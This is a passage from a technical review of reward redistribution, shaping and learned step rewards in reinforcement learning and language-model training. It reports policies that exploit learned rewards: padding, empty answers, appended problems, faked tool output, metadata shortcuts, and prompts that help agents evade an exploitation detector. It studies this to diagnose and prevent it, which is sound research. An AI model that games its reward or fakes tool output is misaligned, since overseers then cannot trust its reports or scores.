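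$$y \approx \frac{\lambda}{100m+2\lambda},$$

which is about 0.01 after one episode if $\lambda=1$. An episode with a single press and no key would lower it only to 0.33. Ten presses multiply the predicted error by ten and its square by a hundred, so an agent that exploits the lamp heavily also produces strong evidence against it.

A frozen model is not updated on this evidence. It keeps assigning 0.5 to each press, so further training only makes the agent better at collecting that credit. The true return may fall to zero while the credited return rises from 1 to 5, and someone who monitors only the credited return would see steady improvement.

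Refitting works only if the true return is still available for new episodes, and only after the agent has made the mistake at least once. Such a mistake may be acceptable in a game, but not in a task where one bad episode does serious harm.

The new episodes also need enough weight in training. If a replay buffer holds 10,000 episodes and the model trains on random batches of 32, one new episode appears in about one batch in 300, and the agent keeps training on the wrong rewards in the meantime. An agent that learns from stored steps must also recompute their rewards with the updated model, or the old credit will continue to influence it.

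A flexible model may correct the error only partly. If its input shows whether the agent holds the key, it can fit the new episodes by reducing the credit for presses made without the key. Presses made with the key may still earn 0.5 each. Given more time in the room, the agent could fetch the key and press ten times, earning 5.5 in credit when the true return is 1. The model would have to be trained on those episodes too to remove the remaining error.

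Fresh episodes do not help if the agent keeps producing the two events together. Suppose pressing the switch lowers the true return by 0.1, so every successful episode with the key and one press returns 0.9. A model that splits this equally assigns 0.45 to each event. This credit implies that not pressing the switch would lower the return by 0.45, when it would actually raise it by 0.1. Refitting the model gives the same split until the agent tries the key without pressing the switch.

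### Advantages added up as rewards

Credit can also mislead an agent by measuring a different quantity from the one the agent needs. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study this problem in models trained on human preferences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. A person compares two short segments of behaviour and chooses the better one. The usual training method assumes the choice depends on the sum of rewards within each segment.

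People may instead judge how close each segment comes to optimal behaviour. In one example from the paper, every step gives a reward of −1 and both segments last two steps, so each has a total reward of −2. One segment follows an optimal path to the goal. The other ends two steps further from the goal than it began, so it has a regret of 4. Regret is the expected return lost compared with optimal behaviour. Most people would probably prefer the optimal segment even though the total rewards are equal.

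If preferences follow regret, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for worse ones. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies. No action earns more than 0, so no policy can collect a positive total. Only a policy that always takes a best action reaches 0. This is true at any discount factor, and the agent can simply choose the action with the highest immediate reward.

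Exact advantages measured against any fixed policy $\pi$ also preserve the ranking of policies when there is no discounting. Their sum over an episode of another policy is, on average, that policy's expected return minus the expected return of $\pi$. The subtracted term is the same for every policy. As with the counterfactual Shapley credits, the reference policy must stay fixed while policies are compared.

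Errors in learned advantages can matter when the advantages are added up. Knox and colleagues show that the best policies can change only if the highest learned advantage in some state is not 0. The effect then depends on how much learned advantage an agent can collect in a loop that returns to the same state.

For example, suppose the true advantage of leaving a room is 0 and that of pacing up and down in it is −0.1. The learned values are 0.3 too high for both actions, so leaving scores 0.3 and pacing scores 0.2. An agent that picks the highest immediate score correctly leaves. An agent that maximizes the sum of the scores keeps pacing, because it gets a total score of 2.3 if it paces ten times before leaving and only 0.3 if it leaves immediately. Holmes and Chi described a similar failure in CliffWalking, where positive credit before the goal could keep the agent returning to the same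 state.

Scores that are too low cause the opposite mistake. Suppose every score is 0.3 too low, the goal is five steps away, and quitting now has a true advantage of −0.7. Walking to the goal scores −0.3 five times, for a total of −1.5, while quitting scores −1. An agent that adds up the scores will quit, but one that compares immediate scores will keep walking.

The two ways of using credit are therefore vulnerable to different errors:

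| Error in the credit | Agent picks the highest immediate credit | Agent adds up all credit without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| All actions in a room score 0.3 too high | No effect | Staying in the room pays |
| A worthless action earns 1, and the agent loses 1 at the end | Chooses the worthless action | No effect |

Knox and colleagues conclude that choosing the action with the highest learned advantage is simpler and better than treating the advantage as a reward. If an algorithm has to add up the advantages, subtracting each state's highest advantage from every advantage in that state would make the highest 0 everywhere. An agent that maximizes the sum would then prefer the same actions as one that picks the highest advantage in each state.

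The same reasoning has been applied to language models trained on human preferences. Some training methods treat each reply in a conversation as a separate one-step task, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but an advantage already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

### Potentials and shares of the return

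Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, prevents loops from paying even under discounting. It assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the true reward whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted additions sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, because all the terms in between cancel. The agent's policy cannot affect the first state. If the final state has potential 0, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, however poorly the potentials reflect what matters in the game.

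Suppose a lit lamp has potential 0.5 and an unlit one has potential 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, the agent receives a reward of 0.45 for switching the lamp on, −0.05 for each further step with the lamp on, and −0.5 for switching it off. The discounted rewards sum to zero however often the agent presses the switch. The small penalty at each step makes up for the discounting that weakened RUDDER's final correction.

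The condition on the final state is essential because if a lit lamp kept its potential of 0.5 at the end, the agent would gain by leaving it on. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that adding one extra final state with potential 0 solves this. They also suggest subtracting a constant from all potentials, but the constant depends on the episode's first and last potentials, so a single constant works only if those two potentials are the same in every episode.

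Another way to match totals is to divide the true return into shares. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, do this for teams of agents. The reward of agent $i$ at step $t$ is

$$r_{i,t}=w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\,w^{\text{time}}_t\,R_{\text{ep}}(\tau).$$

A learned model sets the time weights, which add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights, which add up to 1 at each step. Because of these constraints, the model can only influence how the return is divided. In the lamp game, ten presses without the key would each receive 0, because the return is 0.

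Kapoor and colleagues claim that their method preserves the optimal policies, and their theorem doesn't require the weights to be accurate. For a single agent without discounting, the claim holds because the redistributed rewards add up to the original return. When several agents each maximise their own reward, the proof has a gap. It treats the cumulative share of the return as a potential, but the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current state, and this share depends on the final return and on how the episode ends. An ordinary potential adds an amount that the agent cannot influence, but here each agent can increase its own total by securing a larger share.

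Suppose a football player can either pass or shoot. As in the theorem, each player receives the full team return plus its own share of that return. Passing leads to a team return of 10, of which the passer's share is 10%, and shooting leads to a return of 8, of which the shooter's share is 70%. The player therefore receives $10+1=11$ for passing and $8+5.6=13.6$ for shooting. Shooting maximises the player's own reward, although the team does better if the player passes.

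The same example contradicts the paper's claim that redistribution preserves the direction of each agent's policy update. The proof multiplies each episode's return by the agent's share, then treats that share as a constant that only changes the size of the update. If the share depends on what the agent chooses, it can also reverse the update's direction. In the example, passing more often raises the team's expected return but lowers the player's expected reward.

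Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, warning that a simpler scheme that rewards agents only for their own contributions can make them greedy and discourage cooperation. The guarantee would hold if every agent received the sum of all agents' shares, since each would then maximise the team return. However, the method would no longer separate the agents' contributions.

In the paper's experiments, removing the normalisation made learning unstable and led to worse policies in the two environments tested. This supports using normalisation to stabilise training. The experiments do not test whether each agent's best policy stays the same, because that would require tasks in which actions that increase an agent's share can reduce the team's return.

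The lamp game allows a direct comparison of these safeguards for a single agent. Suppose the true reward and any final correction arrive nineteen steps after the first action. The agent either presses the switch in each of the first ten steps, or takes the key at the ninth step and presses once at the tenth. The table shows the total value of each choice:

| What the agent receives | Ten presses, $\gamma=1$ | Key and one press, $\gamma=1$ | Ten presses, $\gamma=0.9$ | Key and one press, $\gamma=0.9$ |
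|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | 5 | 1 | 3.26 | 0.41 |
| Fitted reward after one refit, $\lambda=1$ | 0.10 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Fitted reward and final correction | 0 | 1 | 2.58 | 0.41 |
| Fitted reward and evenly spread correction | 0 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.41 |
| Shares of the true return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| True reward with any valid potential | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |

Without discounting, every safeguard makes the key the better choice. At $\gamma=0.9$, both versions of the residual correction still favour the lamp, although spreading the correction evenly helps somewhat because part of it arrives early. Refitting makes the key the better choice at either discount factor here, but only once the data include an episode with ten presses.

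The shares also give the right answer in this game, but they can fail under discounting in others. For example, a return of 1 credited entirely to the first step is worth 1, while a return of 5 credited entirely nineteen steps later is worth 0.68. Only the potentials always preserve the ranking of policies under the true discounted reward, whatever values they take. However, the true reward still arrives at the end, so they may do little to speed up learning.

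### When the agent cannot reach the preserved optimum

On the Trace-Back task, learning can be very slow even when the optimal policy is unchanged. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with three potential-based methods, each with three potential functions derived from the redistributed reward. Over 100 trials per setting, RUDDER learned much faster, and its advantage grew exponentially with the delay. They attribute the difference to the delayed reward that shaping leaves in place. The task was designed to expose this weakness, so the result does not show that potential-based methods are always slow.

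An agent may also never reach an optimal policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues state that RUDDER's learning process converges under standard assumptions, but that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove because some stable points may not be optimal. At such a point, learning stops because small changes to the policy bring no improvement, even though a very different policy would earn more.

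Exact credit can lead to the same result. Suppose fetching the key gives a reward of −0.1 and opening the door gives 5, but the agent opens the door in only 1% of the episodes in which it has the key. Fetching the key then changes its expected return by $0.01\times5-0.1=-0.05$. Exact credit would therefore discourage the agent from fetching the key, and without the key it cannot practise opening the door. Its return would then settle at 0, although an agent that always opened the door would get 4.9. The original delayed reward causes the same problem, and redistributing it while matching the totals does not remove the problem.

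Misplaced credit can make such traps more likely. When pressing the useless button earns 1 immediately and loses 1 nineteen steps later, simple temporal-difference learning has to pass the loss back through many value estimates. Until it does, the button appears to give a net gain. If the agent reduces its random exploration before then, it may stop trying the key before its value estimates are accurate. In their three artificial tasks, Arjona-Medina and colleagues kept 20% of the agent's choices random, which gave it repeated chances to try the better action.

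## Experiments on agents trained with learned step rewards

Misplaced credit can make an agent learn more slowly, make the learned reward diverge from the true reward, or lead the agent to collect learned reward while failing at its task. Most of the experiments described so far compared learning speed or final scores, and a low score alone does not show which of these effects occurred. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to train an agent on the learned reward and record both rewards throughout.

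### Atari Skiing without the game's reward

In the Atari game Skiing, the player steers down a slope through gates. The penalties for missed gates arrive as a single total at the end, after up to 2,000 steps. Raposo and colleagues added Synthetic Returns to IMPALA, a standard algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. When they set the weight of the game's own reward to zero, only the credit model still trained on it.

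The agent reached human performance in Skiing in fewer than 1.5 billion steps, while IMPALA without credit failed to learn the game. Agent57 was, as far as Raposo and colleagues knew, the first deep-learning agent to reach human performance in Skiing, and it needed 43.5 billion steps in its best run. So an agent can perform very well when trained on credit alone, at least when the credit model keeps learning from the true return.

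The published curves show only the best four of 40 runs, so they don't show how often a new attempt would succeed. Each run had its own seed and randomly drawn settings, and the researchers stopped the less promising runs early. They found considerable variation between seeds, even within narrow ranges of settings. The curves for plain IMPALA also show its best four runs, which makes the comparison fairer.

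The paper also doesn't report the total learned credit for Skiing, only the game's score. An agent can score high despite a good deal of spurious credit, as long as useful actions still receive more credit than the alternatives. In the simpler game Catch, Raposo and colleagues did compare credit with known events. In each episode, 20 balls fall, and the agent receives the points for all its catches at the end. Credit rose at successful catches and dipped slightly at misses. The agent learned to catch all 20 balls, while plain IMPALA averaged 13 after more than three times as many steps.

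In tasks other than Skiing, the agent received both the credit and the game's reward, which can count the same reward twice. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can "create" reward this way. They saw no harm from it, which they attribute to their low discount factor.

Detecting exploitation requires both the total learned reward and the true return for the same episodes. On its own, a high learned total can be mistaken for success, as in the lamp game, and a low true return for slow learning. RUDDER's residual correction makes the two totals always match, so the size of the correction is the quantity to report when it is used.

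### Rewards learned from comparisons

Tien and colleagues measured both totals in an early controlled study of rewards learned from preferences. Their reward model receives pairs of whole trajectories, with a label for the better one in each pair. As is usual for preferences, it compares sums of step rewards. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is a trajectory's sum, the model predicts that trajectory $B$ beats trajectory $A$ with probability

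$$P(A \prec B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}} .$$

Like return decomposition, reward learning from comparisons has to divide a judgement about a whole trajectory among its steps. But a comparison contains less information than an observed return. If two episodes return 11 and 10, a model fitted to returns has to match both numbers, while a model fitted to comparisons only has to rank the first episode above the second. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between episodes of equal length. If a key and a lamp always occur together, returns at least fix the sum of their credits at 1, whereas any positive sum fits a comparison between a success and a failure, and a larger sum fits it better.

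The study used computer-generated labels. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and ranked the resulting trajectories by their true reward. The largest data set contained 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 pairs. They then trained new policies on the learned reward for a million steps, with three seeds, and compared them with policies trained on the true reward.

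In Reacher, a jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. In each pair of figures below, the first belongs to the policy trained on the learned reward and the second to the policy trained on the true reward:

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
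| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned and true rewards have different scales, so only the two figures within a pair are comparable. In all three tasks above, the learned reward ranked the worse policy higher, so the fault lay in the learned reward itself. A policy can also fail when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

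HalfCheetah, the running robot, was a partial exception. With the largest data set, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191. The learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, but the search for a good policy failed. Tien and colleagues point out that the true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives as an input.

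More data did not reliably improve the policies. In Reacher, increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true reward of the resulting policy fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, however, more data raised the success rate from 6% to 60%.

### How small correlations became large rewards

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast-moving arms had earned slightly more reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy spun much faster than any arm in the data, which turned that small weight into a large reward. The model correctly ranked a trajectory with a folded, non-spinning arm below a successful reach. As with repeated presses of the lamp's switch, the model fitted the old trajectories well but incorrectly rewarded behaviour that they did not contain.

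Tien and colleagues then removed the distractor features a few at a time. Reacher's true reward depends on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and on the force used, so joint angles and joint speeds are irrelevant. The policy's performance fell almost linearly as the model received more of these irrelevant features. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the main error involved a feature that does matter. In successful attempts, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front, and the model learned to reward a low signed distance to the mouth instead of a small absolute distance. The policy therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A mask like GRD's would not prevent this error, since it can only keep or drop a feature.

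Hiding a relevant feature also caused failures. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in only 4% of attempts, compared with 97% with full information. A policy with the same limited view succeeded in 99% of attempts when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

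A larger reward network could make the problem worse. The researchers measured how far each network was from the true reward, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. The larger network was closer than the smaller one on the training data (0.21 against 0.23) but further away on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.71 against 0.60). They also tried penalising policies for leaving the training data, but the agent exploited the network that computed the penalty and did even worse.

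This is strong evidence that optimising a learned reward can make an agent fail at the task, because the researchers measured both the learned and the true reward and identified the features responsible. The evidence on timing is weaker, because the true reward accumulates throughout an episode and none of the tasks isolates one early decision whose reward comes much later.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) supplements each preference with a stated reason and aligns the model's representation of a trajectory with that reason. It reports significantly less causal confusion than with existing methods. In Reacher, a reason such as "the tip touched the target" would help by identifying the relevant feature even when speed fits the labels equally well.

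### Step labels from final answers

A process reward model for mathematics can learn from human labels that mark each step as right or wrong, as in the data set PRM800K. Labels can also be derived from final answers. The usual approach samples completions from each step and labels the step with the share that reach the right answer, a success rate like those in *RREDCoT*. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as computationally demanding. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) applies the same idea to single tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. It samples 256 completions from just before a token and 256 from just after it, then compares the average rewards.

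A wrong step can get a high label. Suppose 90% of a model's completions from some point would reach the right answer. The model then makes a sign error, but it usually corrects the error later, so 75% of completions still succeed and the faulty step is labeled 0.75. If one successful completion were enough to mark a step as good, this step would almost certainly pass.

The success rate changes by −0.15, so using the change as credit correctly penalizes the step. This is RUDDER's redistribution, with sampled completions in place of a return predictor. The step gets positive credit only when training uses the success rate itself as its reward. Sampling error can also hide a change of this size, since the standard error of the change is about 0.19 with eight completions at each point and 0.03 with 256.

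Some algorithms don't use step scores. GRPO, which is common in training for reasoning, instead samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) explains that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, every token in a right answer gets the same positive credit and every token in a wrong answer gets the same negative credit. A mistake in a right answer therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

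Much of this spurious credit can cancel. If four of eight answers are right, each right answer adds 0.5 to the credit of its steps and each wrong one adds −0.5, before any rescaling. A faulty step that occurs in one right answer and three wrong ones gets a total of −1. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* found that repeated updates on one fixed batch widened the gap in sampled value between the tokens that training promoted and those it suppressed. Because the credit here comes directly from checked answers, the policy has no learned step score to exploit, and misplaced credit mainly adds noise.

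PRIME is closer to return decomposition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes PRIME's step rewards as derived from outcome labels and the policy's own attempts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also notes that the attempts come from the current policy, so new behaviour keeps supplying new labels. Cheng and colleagues compared a PRIME-trained model with their own models on five mathematics benchmarks. The PRIME-trained model averaged 48.9, while a model trained from the same starting model on checked answers alone averaged 48.3. The training recipes differ in other ways, and final benchmark scores cannot show whether PRIME's step rewards were correct.

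### Why the way scores add up matters

Exploitation also depends on how training combines the step scores. Suppose a solution has five steps and a wrong answer. The reward model gives 0.9 to each of the first four steps and 0.3 to the last, where the mistake is. The policy could insert ten harmless steps that score 0.9 each, or replace the whole solution with one empty remark that also scores 0.9:

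| How training combines the scores | Original solution | With ten extra steps | One empty remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.9 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sum of logarithms | −1.63 | −2.68 | −0.11 |
| Changes in score, with a residual correction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summing positive scores rewards padding, while averaging rewards both padding with easy steps and writing very little. Taking the minimum removes the gain from padding but favours short answers, because every additional step is another chance of a low score. The logarithmic form, which appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, favours short answers even more strongly, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Only the last scheme rewards all three answers appropriately, and it has to check the final answer to do so.

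Cheng and colleagues compared the sum with the minimum in training. They fitted their reward model to PRM800K, so its labels came from people and the results concern exploited step scores rather than redistributed outcomes. In the minimum version, if $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n), & t\le w\\ 0, & t>w .\end{cases}$$

If four steps score 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, summing gives returns of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the policy would learn to repeat the opening of a failed solution. Taking the minimum gives −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, which discourages everything up to and including the mistake. In an example from the paper, summing encouraged general remarks about how to approach the problem and discouraged the faulty attempt at a solution. A policy can follow both incentives by making the remarks and never attempting a solution.

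With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average benchmark score had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse, just as adding the true reward was not enough in the lamp game.

With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved model averaged 49.3. At step 270, however, the learned score rose while the rate of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. They detected it by recording whether answers were correct, even when the policy did not train on that information.

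By then the policy was replying "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or writing nothing. The researchers blame the reward model's left-to-right design, in which a step's score cannot depend on whether a solution follows. Using a minimum favors short answers, which probably contributed. When they combined the minimum with checked answers for a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the average reached 53.3.

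Checking answers did not remove every problem. In another run, with step rewards at double weight, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in correct answers. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried treating these solutions as wrong, but the policy shifted to forms of repetition that their detector missed.

### Padding, merging and empty answers

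*ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that learned to raise or lower the number of steps to suit the reward. When part of the reward was the average step score, they broke simple operations into many tiny steps. For example, adding fifteen trivial correct steps to a five-step solution with one error raises the share of correct steps from 80% to 95%. When another version of the reward divided by the number of steps, policies put the whole solution into one step, which earned the full score if the reward model accepted it. Policies also learned to append a different problem, which the reward model then judged in place of the real one. Test accuracy then fell to nearly zero while the training reward was at its maximum. *ScalePRM* trains its reward model without ground truth, so these scores were not redistributed outcomes either.

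*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a reward model trained on labelled steps with one trained without labels. Policies exploited both, and the supervised model led to empty or nonsensical answers like those Cheng and colleagues saw. In a follow-up run with a different reward model, these answers disappeared, but the policy wrote its entire solution as a single long step.

Repetition also appeared outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model wrote critiques of answers and earned a process reward for resembling human-written critiques. Late in training, it repeated the same critique many times. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, which is direct evidence of exploitation, though this case again involved human feedback. The remedy was to instruct the similarity-scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

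*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) says that policies often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, but presents this as a known tendency, not a measured result. It subtracts 0.3 from the reward when circular reasoning does not reach the right answer. An exactly right answer earns the full base reward of 1 whatever the steps look like, so step scores matter only for wrong answers.

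*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between step scores and accuracy. The researchers trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only the scores of existing process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in score to stylistic shortcuts. Accuracy stagnated rather than collapsed, so the experiment does not show a capable model losing its skill.

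Policies trained with the study's two families of reward model, Skywork and Qwen, behaved differently. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success at each step, and training used its score for the last step. The policy learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. Qwen's model identifies the first error, and training used the minimum step score, which favours short responses. The policy learned to write as little as possible. Skywork's scores resemble labels derived from outcomes, but this does not establish how the model was trained. The study is therefore firm evidence about learned step scores but only suggestive evidence about redistributed outcomes.

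### CVT-RL and interventions on single steps

CVT-RL takes its credit from verified outcomes and tests individual steps by changing them. It comes from the original version, dated June 2026, of the work by Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. The agents search for information, use tools and then give an answer. At selected steps, the method deletes the step, paraphrases it, substitutes other evidence or alters a tool's output. A frozen copy of the policy, $\mu$, then finishes the task. The credit for step $a$ after history $h$ is

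$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[Y\mid h,a]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[Y\mid h,a'],$$

where $a'$ is the replacement and $Y$ is verified success at the end. This is the intervention test for spurious credit, applied to one step at a time.

The credit a step gets depends on whether it is deleted or replaced, and with what. If an agent looks up the same fact twice, deleting either search changes nothing, so both get zero credit. Replacing one result with false information could change the answer. Meng and colleagues stress that these are different effects and that none of them equals the step's total effect under a policy that continues to learn. Interventions can also produce situations unlike any the agent would normally meet. A filter cut the share of such cases from 13–17% to 5–7%.

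The paper reports exploitation in 3.9% of runs with CVT-RL and 7.2% with a baseline given the same information. Exploitation includes finishing without supporting evidence, using shortcuts in the task's metadata and faking tool output. These are ways to get past the final check, whereas spurious credit is an error in rewarding the steps before it, so the exploitation rate is weak evidence of how much spurious credit remained.

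These rates come from an automatic detector that wrongly flagged about 3% to 4% of honest runs in tests, roughly the same share as it flagged among all CVT-RL runs. The human audit is therefore a better guide. Three annotators judged a sample of 600 runs without knowing which method had produced each one. They found exploitation in 4.6% of the runs with CVT-RL and 8.1% with the same baseline. When another model supplied prompts designed to help agents evade the detector, the rates rose to 7.1% and 10.8%.

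Counterfactual credit probably does not account for most of the difference, and the method's training constraints seem to have reduced exploitation more. A version that used only the counterfactual advantage had an exploitation rate of 6.8%, barely below the baseline's 7.2%. Removing the constraints while keeping the method's other parts raised the rate from 3.9% to 12.9%. With eight replayed steps per episode, the full method generated 3.9 times as much text as ordinary training.

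A revised version changes the title, the method's name (now PCCC-RL) and the main experiments. It compares the agent's action with a feasible alternative chosen without knowledge of what happened later. To save computation, it predicts each action's credit and replays only a random subset. If $m$ is the predicted credit, $D$ the difference found by replay and $q$ the probability of a replay, the estimate is

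$$m+\frac{S}{q}\,(D-m),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the replay takes place and 0 otherwise. For example, with a prediction of 0.2, a replayed difference of 0.6 and a replay probability of one quarter, the estimate is 1.8 when the replay takes place and 0.2 when it does not. The average is 0.6, so replay corrects the prediction's error on average, at the price of a noisier estimate for any single step.

The revised experiments use HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two question sets that require several pieces of evidence. An answer counts only if it is right and has complete supporting evidence. PCCC-RL reached 56.7% on HotpotQA and 36.8% on MuSiQue, each about four percentage points higher than a baseline with the same access to replays. Meng and colleagues report that the gain builds up over many updates and that the effect of any single update is uncertain. The revised abstract gives no exploitation rate,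 so the 3.9% applies only to the earlier method and its tasks.
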